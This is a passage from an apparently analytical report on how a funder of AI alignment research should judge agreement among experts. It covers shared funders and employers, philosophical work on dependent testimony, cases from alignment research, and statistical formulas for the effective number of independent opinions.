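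The result can't be counted as 100 independent endorsements of each topic, because everyone responded to the same draft and discussed it together. Some contributors worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so they were commenting on a synthesis of their own employers' lists. The procedure also aimed for broad consensus, so a topic could stay in because nobody objected to it, and the finished text does not record how many people would have listed it unprompted.

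The process does provide some evidence. Participants had a chance to object to topics they thought worthless, so a topic's survival suggests that it had no strong and organised opposition.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities" after a second conference, with people from 13 countries. But it updates the 2025 text, and all eight members of the original committee sit on the new 14-member steering committee. The lead writers of the update include two of the people who coordinated the writing in 2025. The 2026 participants could have rejected the earlier priorities, so their agreement should count, but much less than if a new group had written the same list from scratch.

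### Who pays and employs the researchers

Researchers who have never met may still depend on the same funder. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory from Manifund, a smaller funder, lists roughly $566 million in funding for 2025, of which $409 million, or about 72%, came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The share is approximate because the directory may count some money twice and Coefficient does not publish every grant. The figures also cover all AI safety work, including policy.

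The field may be becoming less dependent on Coefficient. Coefficient's share of funding is expected to be about 54% in 2026, as the OpenAI Foundation plans to give around $250 million and Longview Philanthropy around $200 million. Its share of AI safety funding could be lower, because Coefficient's $1 billion figure for 2026 includes money for other catastrophic risks.

Separate funds can have the same donors. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna supplies most of Coefficient's money, also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn provided the other $34 million. Both men also support a newer fund, Lightcone Commons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has twelve evaluators of its own and Lightcone Commons has fifteen, so the two funds can reach different judgments despite sharing donors. But advisers overlap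 as well, since the head of the Transformative AI Fund is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons.

Coefficient's money also reaches people at the start of their careers. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to AI safety, received a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025 and has raised $71 million in total. In September 2026 it took over Coefficient's grants for people changing careers. A newcomer could now take a BlueDot course, live on a BlueDot grant and then join a research group that Coefficient funds. One respondent to the Summit survey complained that most AI safety fellowships serve as internship programmes for the AI companies.

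Employment is much less concentrated than funding. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 68 active technical organisations with the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff. The largest, the UK's AI Security Institute, has 50 of them, or 8%, and the ten largest together have about half. But the picture changes within a single agenda:

| Category in the list | Staff | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
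| All technical safety | 620 | Ten largest employers: about half |
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic and Goodfire: 57% |
| Evaluations | 100 | AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research: all |

The list puts each organisation in one category, so all 40 of the Anthropic staff it counts appear under interpretability, and evaluators at other companies appear elsewhere. Commenters also pointed out that it misses many academics and Chinese institutes. Still, a funder who consults ten evaluation specialists should check how many different employers they work for.

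Dependence on one funder or employer can affect what people say as well as what they think. Lewars, who advises donors, reports being in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. He runs his own fund and declares a conflict of interest, and his anecdote does not show that anyone misreported a view about research. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because of a researcher's public statements, which it called objectionable and contrary to its values. Grantees may become more careful as a result, although the withdrawal is not evidence that the fund penalises opinions about research agendas.

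Employees face a similar problem when asked about an agenda their company has invested heavily in. Suppose, as before, that 60% of experts privately favour an agenda that will work and 30% favour one that will not, but that half of the doubters now say they favour it. Then 80% would endorse an agenda that will work and 65% would endorse one that will not, so the likelihood ratio of an endorsement drops from 2 to 1.23. An expert who voices doubts despite the pressure provides as much evidence as before, because the pressure silences the same share of doubters whether or not the agenda will work.

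More funders would reduce the pressure, but they might not bring new opinions. Lewars himself raises the objection that new foundations would add little variety if they hired from the same pool, though he thinks there is plenty of talent outside it.

### Noticing a shared source is not enough

Experiments suggest that people often don't discount sources they know are linked. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments in which people were just as confident in a conclusion when all the agreeing reports came from one primary source as when they came from several.

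*Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence* (Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado, 2024) tested whether people fail to notice that one source depends on another, or notice but fail to act on it. Its 80 participants read a medical case and a criminal case. Each began with a 10% chance that the patient had a tumour or that the suspect was guilty. Two investigators, one right 80% of the time and the other 95%, then both reported that this was true. In one case, the second investigator had read the first one's report.

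Participants noticed when the second investigator had read the first report. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the second report's dependence on the first at 46 in that case and 11 otherwise. But their final probabilities were 84% and 87%, respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. The correct answer for two independent reports is 89%. If the second investigator had copied the first, it would be 68% when the more accurate investigator went first and 31% when the less accurate one did. When the second investigator had read the first report, the correct answer depends on how much they relied on it, which participants had to guess.

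Those who saw a stronger link did raise their estimates less after the second report, but this explained only about 4% of the variation.

Strittmatter and colleagues review more encouraging studies, in which people did give more weight to opinions formed separately. In one earlier experiment, people gave more weight to two investigators' matching reports when the investigators had worked independently. But in a follow-up experiment, in which one investigator was more reliable than the other, people mostly ignored whether the reports were independent. A funder's task is closer to the follow-up, because alignment experts differ a lot in how much they know. The participants were members of the public, and experienced grantmakers may do better. Even so, a funder who reads that five experts share a source would be unwise to trust that their own overall impression has taken this into account.

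### What to ask each expert

It is safer to write down where each opinion came from before deciding what the group's agreement is worth. These questions cover the main kinds of link:

| Question for the expert | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|
| Which papers, experiments or demonstrations did most to form your view? Which have you checked yourself? | Shared evidence |
| Whose opinion changed yours, and do you know what theirs was based on? | Conferring, and chains of deference |
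| What did you think before you heard those people's views? | Whether a cascade is hiding contrary evidence |
| How much time have you spent on this particular question? | A borrowed view that sounds like a considered one |
| Who taught you to judge this kind of research, and where have you worked? | Shared background |
| Which assumption, if it were false, would change your answer? | Premises that a whole camp takes for granted |
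| Who pays for your work, and would they gain or lose if this agenda got the money? | Pressure and interests |
| Would you give the same answer under your own name? | A gap between private and public views |

The funder should also record who suggested each expert, and who declined to answer.

Good answers are specific, and *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* gives some examples. In one, a person has put their own numbers into someone else's forecasting framework after 30 minutes' thought and does not know whether they accept all its assumptions. In another, the person defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most. A third has no independent view and doesn't know whom to trust. A funder can use all three answers by counting the first as a partly separate opinion, tracing the second back to Cotra and leaving out the third.

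Suppose ten experts favour an agenda. Four cite the same demonstration, three rely on the judgment of one of those four, one took a course from the person who built the demonstration, and two each ran their own experiment. The demonstration and the two experiments are the main pieces of evidence for the funder to examine. The other eight opinions mostly help confirm that the demonstration was as encouraging as it looked.

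People don't always know where their opinions came from. One commenter on the 2022 survey of forum users wrote that even views that felt like their own were largely affected by two well-known forecasts, whose influence had "trickled down". It is therefore more useful for a funder to ask experts which people and documents influenced their views, and compare the answers across the group, than to ask whether their views are independent.

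It also helps to ask experts both what they would conclude from only the evidence they have examined themselves and what they believe after considering other people's opinions. One contributor to *Broad timelines*, a forum discussion of AI forecasts, usually reports something close to the first "to avoid deference cascades", but admits that the two are hard to separate after many conversations. The second answer may be the expert's best guess, but a funder combining several experts' answers should use the first. Otherwise, the funder would count the same evidence twice when experts have already moved towards each other's views.

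## Whether the agreement could have been predicted

A funder who traces ten opinions to their origins will usually find that some depend on others. Philosophers have argued since 2001 over how much a dependent opinion should count. Their hardest cases are common in alignment research, such as a researcher who trusts a colleague after checking her record, or two researchers who had the same training but have never met.

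### When a second opinion adds nothing

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice could side with the one whom more of the other experts support. Goldman objects with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as accurate as the guru because they always give the same answers, but a novice who has already heard the guru has no reason to become more confident when each follower agrees with him.

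Suppose Ana says that an agenda will work and Ben agrees. By the full form of Bayes' rule, his agreement multiplies the odds by:

chance that Ben agrees with Ana if she is right ÷ chance that he agrees with her if she is wrong

If Ben is a blind follower, he is certain to agree with Ana whether she is right or wrong, so the result is 1 and the funder is left with Ana's opinion alone. The result is also 1 if Ben agrees with her 80% of the time, or only 40%, as long as he is equally likely to agree when she is right and when she is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

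Ben's agreement therefore adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with Ana when she is right than when she is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Ben may have reached his view without relying on Ana, for example by running his own experiment. Or he may have listened to her reasons, thought of objections she had missed, and found that they fail.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a novice can assume that experts are independent given the truth and count them. Goldman thought this was unsafe because the same third party so often influences everyone in a field. Alignment researchers share enough funders, employers and reading lists for that worry to apply to them too. Goldman allowed that scientists who regularly criticise each other may deserve some presumption of independence, so near-unanimity among them can be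 some evidence that they are right. When experts are more evenly split, the smaller group may be more reliable and more independent, so a novice should not decide by numbers alone.

Many philosophers share this view, including Adam Elga and Thomas Kelly, who take opposite sides on whether people should move toward the view of an equally good judge who disagrees with them. Barnett quotes Elga (2010) calling the need for independence "completely uncontroversial" and Kelly (2010) writing that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence."

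G. A. Cohen noticed that almost all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a sharp distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is, while most of those who had studied at Harvard rejected it. Anyone who knew where a philosopher had trained could have predicted their view, so the agreement of another twenty Oxford philosophers would have added little evidence beyond their teachers' agreement.

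### Followers who chose their leader

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that a follower's opinion can add something because followers may have chosen their leader for good reasons. Alves and Posselt explain the objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* by noting that people who repeat a weather forecaster's predictions may be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters.

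For example, suppose the funder gives an agenda even odds before learning that Ana favours it. The funder thinks she is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 80% of the time, or no better than a coin flip, so her support raises the funder's estimate for the agenda from 50% to 65%. Ben knows Ana's record but nothing about the agenda. He has a 90% chance of adopting her view if she is a good judge and a 30% chance if she is not. When he adopts it, the probability that she is a good judge rises from 50% to 75%, and the funder's estimate for the agenda rises to 72.5%.

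So Ben has provided evidence about an agenda he knows nothing about. But a hundred people like him could at most convince the funder that Ana is a good judge, which would put the estimate at 80%. If they all looked at the same record of her past predictions, the estimate might stay below 80%.

This example fits Goldman's formula. Ben has a 67% chance of agreeing with Ana if she is right about the agenda and a 47% chance if she is wrong, because good judges are right more often and Ben is more likely to follow a good judge. Putting those figures into the formula also gives 72.5%. Coady's objection does succeed against anyone who gives an opinion no weight merely because the person holding it deferred to someone else.

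Jennifer Lackey (2013) went further and argued that philosophers do not need a special principle about dependent opinions. Barnett sets out her argument using the exam in which Chad copies Beth. If Chad used his own judgment, by checking Beth's solution or at least checking that she was good at logic, his agreement adds some support. If he copied blindly, his agreement adds nothing. But he would then have copied a hopeless student just as readily, so he is not Beth's intellectual equal, which is already a reason to ignore him.

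Barnett replies that this depends on what makes two people equals. Chad is less rational than Beth but exactly as accurate, because he has all her answers. Elga, one of the philosophers Lackey was criticising, measures equality by accuracy. A funder who compares forecasting records does the same, and would rate Chad and Beth equally. So the funder still needs some principle for discounting Chad.

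### Millions of people with one method

Barnett also describes a case in which nobody copies anyone. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by the way it struts, while Dawn judges it by the chicken's head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either one. When a chicken walks by, Dawn judges it female and the millions all judge it male.

If the millions had judged independently, their verdict would almost certainly be right. But one of the two methods must be wrong about this chicken, and because the methods are equally accurate, the popular one is as likely to be wrong as Dawn's. An onlooker should therefore be 50% confident that the chicken is male. Without Dawn, the onlooker should be 90% confident, the same as if only one person had watched the strut.

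The millions are rational and accurate, and each may have discovered the method alone. A funder who asked who had influenced their views would find no links between them. They still count as one judge, because anyone who knew their method and heard one answer could have predicted the rest.

Barnett defines one person's opinion as completely dependent on another's if, setting aside what the first person turned out to think, it would be rational to be certain of the first opinion given the second. This definition makes dependence relative to what the listener knows. Someone who didn't know that millions of people had all used one method could reasonably be far more impressed by their agreement.

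The definition also covers people who check a source before deferring to it. If you don't know whether Chad decided that Beth was reliable, his agreement is a sign that he did, and you should become more confident. If you already know that he trusts her, his answer adds nothing, and you would have just as much reason to believe Beth if he had missed the exam. For a funder, this means that Ben's trust in Ana counts once, even if he then repeats her views on five agendas.

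People sometimes misapply real methods, unlike the chicken-sexers' method. A second person using the same method can catch the first person's mistakes, so their agreement is slightly stronger evidence than one opinion, though any source they share still limits how strong it can be.

### What the second judge does when the first is wrong

In the standard version of Barnett's exam, Beth and Chad are each right 5/6 of the time, and you have no view of your own about which of two answers is correct. Beth's answer alone makes you about 83% confident. If Chad works separately, the probability that both are right is 5/6 × 5/6 = 25/36, and the probability that both are wrong is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. If he agrees with Beth, your confidence should therefore be 25/26, or about 96%.

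The table applies the same calculation to other ways Chad might answer. When he checks Beth's work, he catches half of her mistakes and never changes a correct answer. When he uses a die, he copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite.

| How Chad answers | Chance that they agree | Chance that he agrees if Beth is right | Chance that he agrees if Beth is wrong | Your confidence if they agree |
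|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies Beth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Copies Beth unless he rolls a six | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Copies Beth after a check | 92% | 100% | 50% | 91% |
| Works separately | 72% | 83% | 17% | 96% |
| Never makes the same mistake as Beth | 67% | 80% | 0% | 100% |

Chad agrees with Beth more often when he checks her work than when he rolls the die, but his agreement is evidence that she is right only when he checks. A funder therefore needs to know more than whether the second expert might have disagreed. The funder has to estimate how likely the second expert would be to agree if the first expert were right, and how likely if she were wrong. Agreement is strong evidence when the first probability is much higher than the second.

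An expert can be very reliable and still tell a funder nothing new. Suppose three judges work separately, each right 5/6 of the time, and a fourth adopts whatever answer most of them give. The fourth is right about 93% of the time, more often than any of the others, but a funder who has already heard from those three could have worked out her answer. A well-read alignment grantmaker who consults three specialists and sides with the majority may be in the same position.

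How much one person's answer depends on another's can also vary from question to question. In one of Barnett's examples, Beth writes her confidence beside each answer. Chad copies her when she is 90% sure, her maximum, and works the problem out himself when she is less sure. His agreement therefore adds nothing when both are 90% confident, but it does add evidence when both are 80% confident. Similarly, an interpretability researcher may have tested one claim about debate herself and taken another on trust, so a funder can't treat everything she says as independent.

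### A colleague won over by an argument

Researchers often agree because one persuaded another, which differs from both copying and reaching the same view independently. In Barnett's example, Beth thinks of an argument and Chad finds it convincing. Anna disagrees and has her own argument, but she has not yet presented it to anyone. All three are equally reliable. How much does Chad's agreement support Beth's view over Anna's?

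Barnett's answer depends on how likely Chad was to accept a good argument from Beth and how likely he was to accept a bad one. Suppose, for simplicity, that her argument is good exactly when her conclusion is true. If Chad is careful, he might accept 80% of her good arguments and 20% of her bad ones. Before counting Anna's view, his agreement would then multiply the odds that Beth's conclusion is true by 4, raising an outsider's confidence in it from 83% to 95%. If he finds Beth very charming, he might accept 90% of her good arguments and 80% of her bad ones, and his agreement would raise that confidence only to 85%.

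When an expert is persuaded by someone else's argument, their agreement can be nearly as good evidence as if they had reached the conclusion through separate work, as long as they often reject the arguments they hear. But if ten careful experts are persuaded by the same argument, their agreement isn't ten times as strong as one expert's, because a flaw subtle enough to get past the first may well get past the others.

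If Beth presented her argument to twenty people and four accepted it, a funder who meets only those four will overestimate how convincing it is. Nobody else has heard Anna's argument, so the funder can't judge its quality from her lack of supporters. A new agenda with one advocate is often in the same position, and the funder could learn more by having a few critical people read the argument than by counting its supporters.

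### Judges who make different mistakes

In the last row of the table, Beth and Chad are never wrong together, so they must be right whenever they agree. This case is extreme, but Barnett points out that a milder form is realistic. Two people may each be strong where the other is weak, so that they seldom make the same mistake. Their agreement is then stronger evidence than agreement between two equally accurate judges who are independent given the truth.

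Mulligan, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives an example with three equally successful racing gamblers. Two of them judge horses by how they look on the morning of the race, and the third uses a mathematical system based on past results. All three are 80% confident that a horse called Judy's Lightning will win. If the first gambler simply averaged the three figures, she would stay at 80%. Mulligan instead has her change her mind in proportion to how far each answer differs from what she expected:

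new confidence = old confidence + weight × (confidence reported − confidence expected)

She expected the gambler who shares her method to say 80%, so his answer changes nothing. She expected the mathematician to say only 40%, because few horses are such strong favourites. With a weight of 0.3, his answer raises her confidence to 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.92. The weight represents how much separate insight he has. She has to choose it by judgment, so the example shows how the calculation works, not how much a second method is worth in practice.

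The philosopher Finnur Dellsén published a proof in 2020 that experts who are less dependent on each other are always more trustworthy when they agree. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, shows that the proof assumes too much, because it takes a more dependent and a less dependent group to be equally likely to agree on a true hypothesis. Dependent groups agree more often overall, so under this assumption all of their extra agreement has to be on false hypotheses. If both groups were instead equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis, the more dependent group would be more trustworthy when it agreed.

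The experts from the start of this report, who each favour 60% of the agendas that will work and 30% of those that will not, can illustrate Wright's point:

| Two experts | Both favour an agenda that will work | Both favour an agenda that will not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent given the truth | 36% | 9% | 4.0 |
| Tend to make the same mistakes | 36% | 20% | 1.8 |
| Tend to recognise the same good agendas | 50% | 9% | 5.6 |

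The third pair might be two people who explain their reasoning to each other. Wright describes two experts, Iris and Jill, who can each rule out some alternatives to a hypothesis. Neither can rule out enough alone, but together they can, so talking makes them more reliable as well as more dependent on each other.

Wright still thinks independence is valuable, but for a different reason. A group that examines a hypothesis from more angles is less likely to miss an error, and it has fewer angles when members simply accept what a colleague tells them or all trained in the same way. Wright compares a committee of three macroeconomists from the US Federal Reserve with one that has a macroeconomist, an experimental economist and a quantitative sociologist. The argument assumes that people with different training notice different errors, which is plausible but not something a formula can prove.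 On this view, a funder checking an interpretability agenda would learn more from a sceptical statistician who understands the work than from a third interpretability researcher.

### Two convergences in alignment research

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth drew opposite lessons from two cases in which people had arrived at the same idea. The first, in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (johnswentworth, 2022), concerns newcomers. Some people wanted to fund almost anyone willing to try alignment research, arguing that funders can't tell in advance who will succeed and so should make many unrelated bets. Wentworth replied that the bets would be related. He guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI, such as an AI that points out problems in another AI's plan. People with a more theoretical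 background tend to reinvent methods for inferring what people want from how they behave, as he did when he started.

If Wentworth's guess is right, the newcomers resemble the people who watch the chicken's strut. They reached the idea separately, but anyone who knew their training could have predicted it. People who train models for a living will think of training another model whether or not it would work. Suppose 75% of them would suggest it if it works and 70% would if it doesn't. Then one person's suggestion has a likelihood ratio of only 1.07.

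For the same reason, their agreement is no evidence *against* the idea. Wentworth thinks the idea is bad, but he needs other arguments to show that, and several commenters disagreed with him. Evhub thought that these were reasonable directions and that the newcomers' mistake was to present "entire research topics" as if they were solutions. Quintin Pope thought that alignment researchers dismiss ideas too quickly, often for the wrong reasons, and that it is very hard to reason correctly about ideas without experiments. Wentworth answered that nobody can prove an idea will fail in such a young field. He thought most people should ignore the unlikely ideas, while perhaps one or two work on them so that the field tries a wider range of approaches.

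Other comments bear on whether agreement among experienced researchers is any less predictable. Wentworth wanted to help newcomers abandon their first ideas sooner. In his training programme, they had practised predicting what he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential early alignment researcher, would say about a plan. Jan Kulveit thought alignment research had probably suffered because too many people had an imaginary Yudkowsky in their heads, pushing them to think in a crude version of his terms. Radford Neal worried that if a mentor gives a wrong reason for an idea's failure, the student may never discover that it is wrong. Wentworth replied that he gives students little direct feedback on their ideas so that they don't defer to him, and that they could tell his views apart from their own. When he disagreed with one student, the student said that the imaginary Wentworth had predicted the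 disagreement.

That reply shows that the student had not simply adopted his conclusions, but it leaves open whether students kept their own sense of which questions matter, which was Kulveit's concern. If a programme moves people from one predictable set of ideas to another, their later agreement is no better evidence than their earlier agreement.

The second convergence was among established theorists. In another post that year, Wentworth wrote that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had all come to work on roughly the same problem: how the concepts inside an AI system correspond to the ones people use to describe the world. He added that interpretability researchers were studying it experimentally, and he took this as a typical sign that a field is about to settle on shared questions and methods.

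The agreement among the three theorists is better evidence than the newcomers' agreement if the theorists would probably have worked on different problems had this one been unimportant. There is some reason to think they would have. They had spent years on alignment, long enough to drop their first ideas, and a reader noted that Christiano's group relied more on heuristics where Wentworth wanted mathematical definitions. But they also belonged to one small community, and Wentworth had discussed the subject with Garrabrant in person. When another reader asked which part of Garrabrant's work he meant, Wentworth said that Garrabrant had not published much on it yet and that the two had not caught up for a while. So the claim that all three were working on the same problem rested largely on Wentworth's judgment. Even if they had converged fully independently, their agreement would mainly have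 shown that the problem was important. It would have shown much less about whether anyone could solve it.

Wentworth gave a 40% chance that within one or two years the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks. The field does not seem to have converged on this. In the 2025 staff count, about a fifth of the field's technical staff worked on interpretability, and Arb Research still found dozens of other agendas. A 40% forecast is consistent with that outcome, and the problem may still be as important as he thought.

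Using AI to help align AI has since become a respectable agenda. The debate agenda is close to the newcomers' idea of having one AI criticise another, and AE Studio's respondents favoured plans to have AI solve alignment over theoretical work. But this popularity needs the same test as the newcomers' suggestions. If many of the idea's current supporters came from machine learning, Wentworth could have predicted their support in 2022 without knowing whether the idea works.

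### Agreement between opponents

Agreement is hardest to predict when it comes from someone who usually disagrees. Mulligan gives an example in which he is 80% confident that a new tax on the rich is just and expects a conservative colleague to be only 20% confident. If the colleague says 20%, Mulligan learns nothing new and stays at 80%. If the colleague says 80%, Mulligan should become more confident, rising to 86% if the weight in his formula is 0.1.

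The same reasoning applies to supporters and critics of an agenda. Compare the earlier enthusiast, who favours 90% of the projects that will work and 45% of those that will not, with a critic who favours 20% and 5%:

| | Enthusiast | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| If they favour the project, the odds that it will work are | multiplied by 2 | multiplied by 4 |
| If they do not, the odds are | divided by 5.5 | divided by 1.2 |

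The funder should take most notice when the critic supports a project or the enthusiast does not. But the critic's support is not strong evidence just because it is rare. If the critic favoured 10% of the projects that will not work, instead of 5%, their support would be no stronger evidence than the enthusiast's.

Opponents can also agree for reasons that have little to do with the truth. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years, while *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change society more gradually. In 2025 the two sides published a statement of their common ground. Readers could have predicted that they would find some, because they were looking for it and could choose words that both sides accepted. The individual points they agreed on are better evidence than the fact that they agreed. Agreement on a claim adds little if both sides had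 already written that it was true. It is worth more if one side had previously resisted the claim, or if the claim fits badly with that side's other views.

These two groups argue mainly about how quickly AI will advance and how society will absorb it. Their differences make them less likely to share a mistake on those questions. A funder should take much less assurance from those differences when deciding whether additional money should go to research on debate or on interpretability, because the two groups may never have disagreed about that.

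## How many independent opinions a group is worth

A funder who has found that ten experts are linked still has to decide how many independent opinions, from one to ten, they are worth. A statistical formula calculates this from the size of the group and the error correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 if the experts' errors are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same errors.

### What averaging removes

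The formula is easiest to derive for numerical estimates. Suppose *n* experts each estimate how much an extra $10 million for debate would reduce the risk of severe harm. Each estimate is the true value plus an error. The errors are zero on average and have variance σ² (the average squared error), and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ.

To find the variance of the group's average, add up the errors, square the total and divide by *n*². The square contains *n* terms in which an error multiplies itself, each worth σ² on average. It also contains *n*(*n* − 1) terms in which one expert's error multiplies another's, each worth ρσ². So

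variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

If the errors were unrelated, the average of *m* experts would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of opinions:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians use the same correction because forty interviews on one street are less informative than forty across a country. Leslie Kish set it out in the 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out what it implies for consulting experts and found that the upper bounds on what a dependent group can contribute "tend to be remarkably low".

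| Error correlation (ρ) | 5 experts | 10 experts | 40 experts | 1,000 experts | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.67 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The ceiling exists because each expert's error has a part shared by the whole group and a part specific to that expert, and averaging shrinks only the second part. The correlation ρ is the shared part's fraction of the error variance. At a correlation of 0.3, the funder gets most of the available benefit from the first five experts, and the next 995 together add about one independent opinion.

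A low ρ can also be a sign of careless experts. Suppose the shared part of the error has a variance of 1. Careful experts add a personal part with a variance of 1, so their ρ is 0.5 and their ceiling is two opinions. Careless experts add a personal part with a variance of 9, so their ρ is 0.1 and their ceiling is ten. But each careless opinion has five times the error variance of a careful one, and however many experts are in either group, the error variance of their average can't fall below the shared 1.

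If experts tend to err in opposite directions, ρ is negative and a group can be worth more independent opinions than it has members. Two people whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 are worth four independent people. This puts numbers on the earlier case of judges who seldom make the same mistake.

### Ten people from one camp, or one from each of four

Alignment researchers do not all have the same correlation with each other. Two people who trained in the same group probably share more errors than two people from rival camps. With *g* camps of *k* people each, every expert has *k* − 1 colleagues in their own camp and (*g* − 1)*k* in the others, so the formula becomes

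*m* = *gk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ_within + (*g* − 1)*k*ρ_between)

Suppose the correlation is 0.6 within a camp and 0.1 between camps. These are illustrative values, since nobody has measured either. Ten people from one camp are then worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6 opinions. One person from each of four camps is worth 4/1.3, or about 3.1. Forty people, ten from each of the four camps, are worth 40/9.4, or about 4.3. A funder could do better with ten people from ten different camps, who are worth about 5.3.

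Giving every expert equal weight can make a larger poll less informative than a smaller one. If a funder polls ten people from one camp and one from each of three others, the simple average of all thirteen answers is worth only 2.3 independent opinions, because the large camp's shared error dominates it. Polling just one person per camp would have been worth more. Averaging within each camp first, and then across the four camps, makes the same thirteen answers worth 3.3.

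These results depend heavily on the correlation between camps. If a mistaken assumption shared by all four camps raised that correlation from 0.1 to 0.3, the forty people would be worth 2.6 opinions instead of 4.3.

### From estimates to odds

A funder usually wants to know how much to raise the probability that an agenda will work, which means multiplying odds instead of averaging estimates. The same correction applies under one common assumption.

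Suppose each expert's impression of the agenda is a number *x*. Impressions average +*d* if the agenda will work and −*d* if it will not. In both cases, each impression follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around that average with variance σ², and the impressions are jointly normal with correlation ρ between any two experts. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for one impression is then 2*dx*/σ². If the impressions were uncorrelated, the funder could add these logarithms, which is the same as multiplying the ratios.

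With correlation, the experts are still interchangeable, so the average impression contains everything the group knows about the question. Its logarithm has the same form, but with the larger variance of a correlated average in place of σ². It works out as

log ratio for the group = (sum of the experts' log ratios) / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2004) derives this result and gives an example. Two forecasters put the probability of an event at 70% and 80%, starting from even odds. If both are well calibrated and their errors are unrelated, the combined forecast should be 90%, higher than either. If their errors have a correlation of 0.95, it should be 76%, because the two forecasts contain nearly the same information.

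Kahn also simulated ten forecasters at correlations of 0, 0.2 and 0.5. A method that treated them as independent did as well as any at a correlation of 0 but got rapidly worse as the correlation and the number of forecasters increased. Averaging their probabilities did worse than the corrected method at low correlations and about as well at 0.5.

The correction changes the calculation for the ten experts who each have a likelihood ratio of 2. The funder gives the agenda a 20% chance, which is odds of 0.25, and all ten favour it. If they all come from one camp with a correlation of 0.6, they are worth 1.56 opinions:

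posterior odds = 0.25 × 2^1.56 ≈ 0.74

That is a probability of 42%, compared with 99.6% if the experts were independent. The table applies the same calculation to other groups in which everyone favours the agenda, with correlations of 0.6 within camps and 0.1 between them.

| Who favours the agenda | People | Effective number of opinions | Funder's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from one camp | 10 | 1.6 | 42% |
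| One from each of four camps | 4 | 3.1 | 68% |
| Ten from each of four camps | 40 | 4.3 | 83% |
| One from each of ten camps | 10 | 5.3 | 91% |

When ρ is high, the experts' quality matters more than their number. Adding any number of people from the same camp could raise the 42% to at most 44%. Replacing the ten with ten people from an equally close-knit camp whose endorsements each have a ratio of 3 would raise it to 58%.

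### Why votes are harder

The derivation assumed that the funder is given each expert's impression as a number. A funder who hears only "yes" or "no" has less information and can no longer work out how much the experts' agreement is worth from the correlation between their votes alone.

In the earlier example, ten experts each had a ratio of 2, but all relied on the same widely read demonstration. The correlation between two experts' votes is 0.63 if the agenda will work and 0.57 if it will not, so roughly 0.6 either way. When all ten favoured the agenda, the exact answer was 38%, close to the formula's 42%.

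Now suppose that the experts repeat one person's opinion on 60% of agendas, and on the rest they all judge separately. This also gives a correlation of 0.6. But the results are very different if someone dissents:

| Source of the correlation | All ten in favour | Nine in favour, one against |
|---|---|---|
| Normal impressions (the formula) | 42% | 38% |
| One shared demonstration | 38% | 38% |
| Copying on 60% of agendas | 33% | 99% |

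In the copying case, a single dissenting vote shows that the experts judged this agenda separately, so the nine endorsements count almost in full. The funder should therefore be far more confident in the agenda after nine endorsements out of ten than after ten out of ten. No formula that uses only the group's size and the correlation among its members' votes could produce this result.

Jury theorems for correlated votes have the same difficulty. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the effective-number formula for votes by matching the variance of the vote share, and notes that at a correlation of 0.1, the vote share of a thousand-member committee varies about as much as that of ten independent voters. But this variance does not determine how often the majority is right. In a very large group, the majority is right whenever the circumstances the voters share make each of them more likely to be right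 than wrong.

Consider two groups whose members are all right 60% of the time. In the first, members are right 55% of the time on half of the questions and 65% of the time on the other half. In the second, they are right 61.25% of the time on sixteen questions out of seventeen, and 40% of the time on the seventeenth, where something misleads them all. Both groups have a correlation of about 0.01, so the formula gives both a ceiling of 96 independent opinions. A majority of 96 independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would be right about 98% of the time. But as the first group grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches 100%, while the second group's majority is never right more than 94% of the time. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) points out that different kinds of dependence can produce very different majority accuracies even when the pairwise correlations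 are the same.

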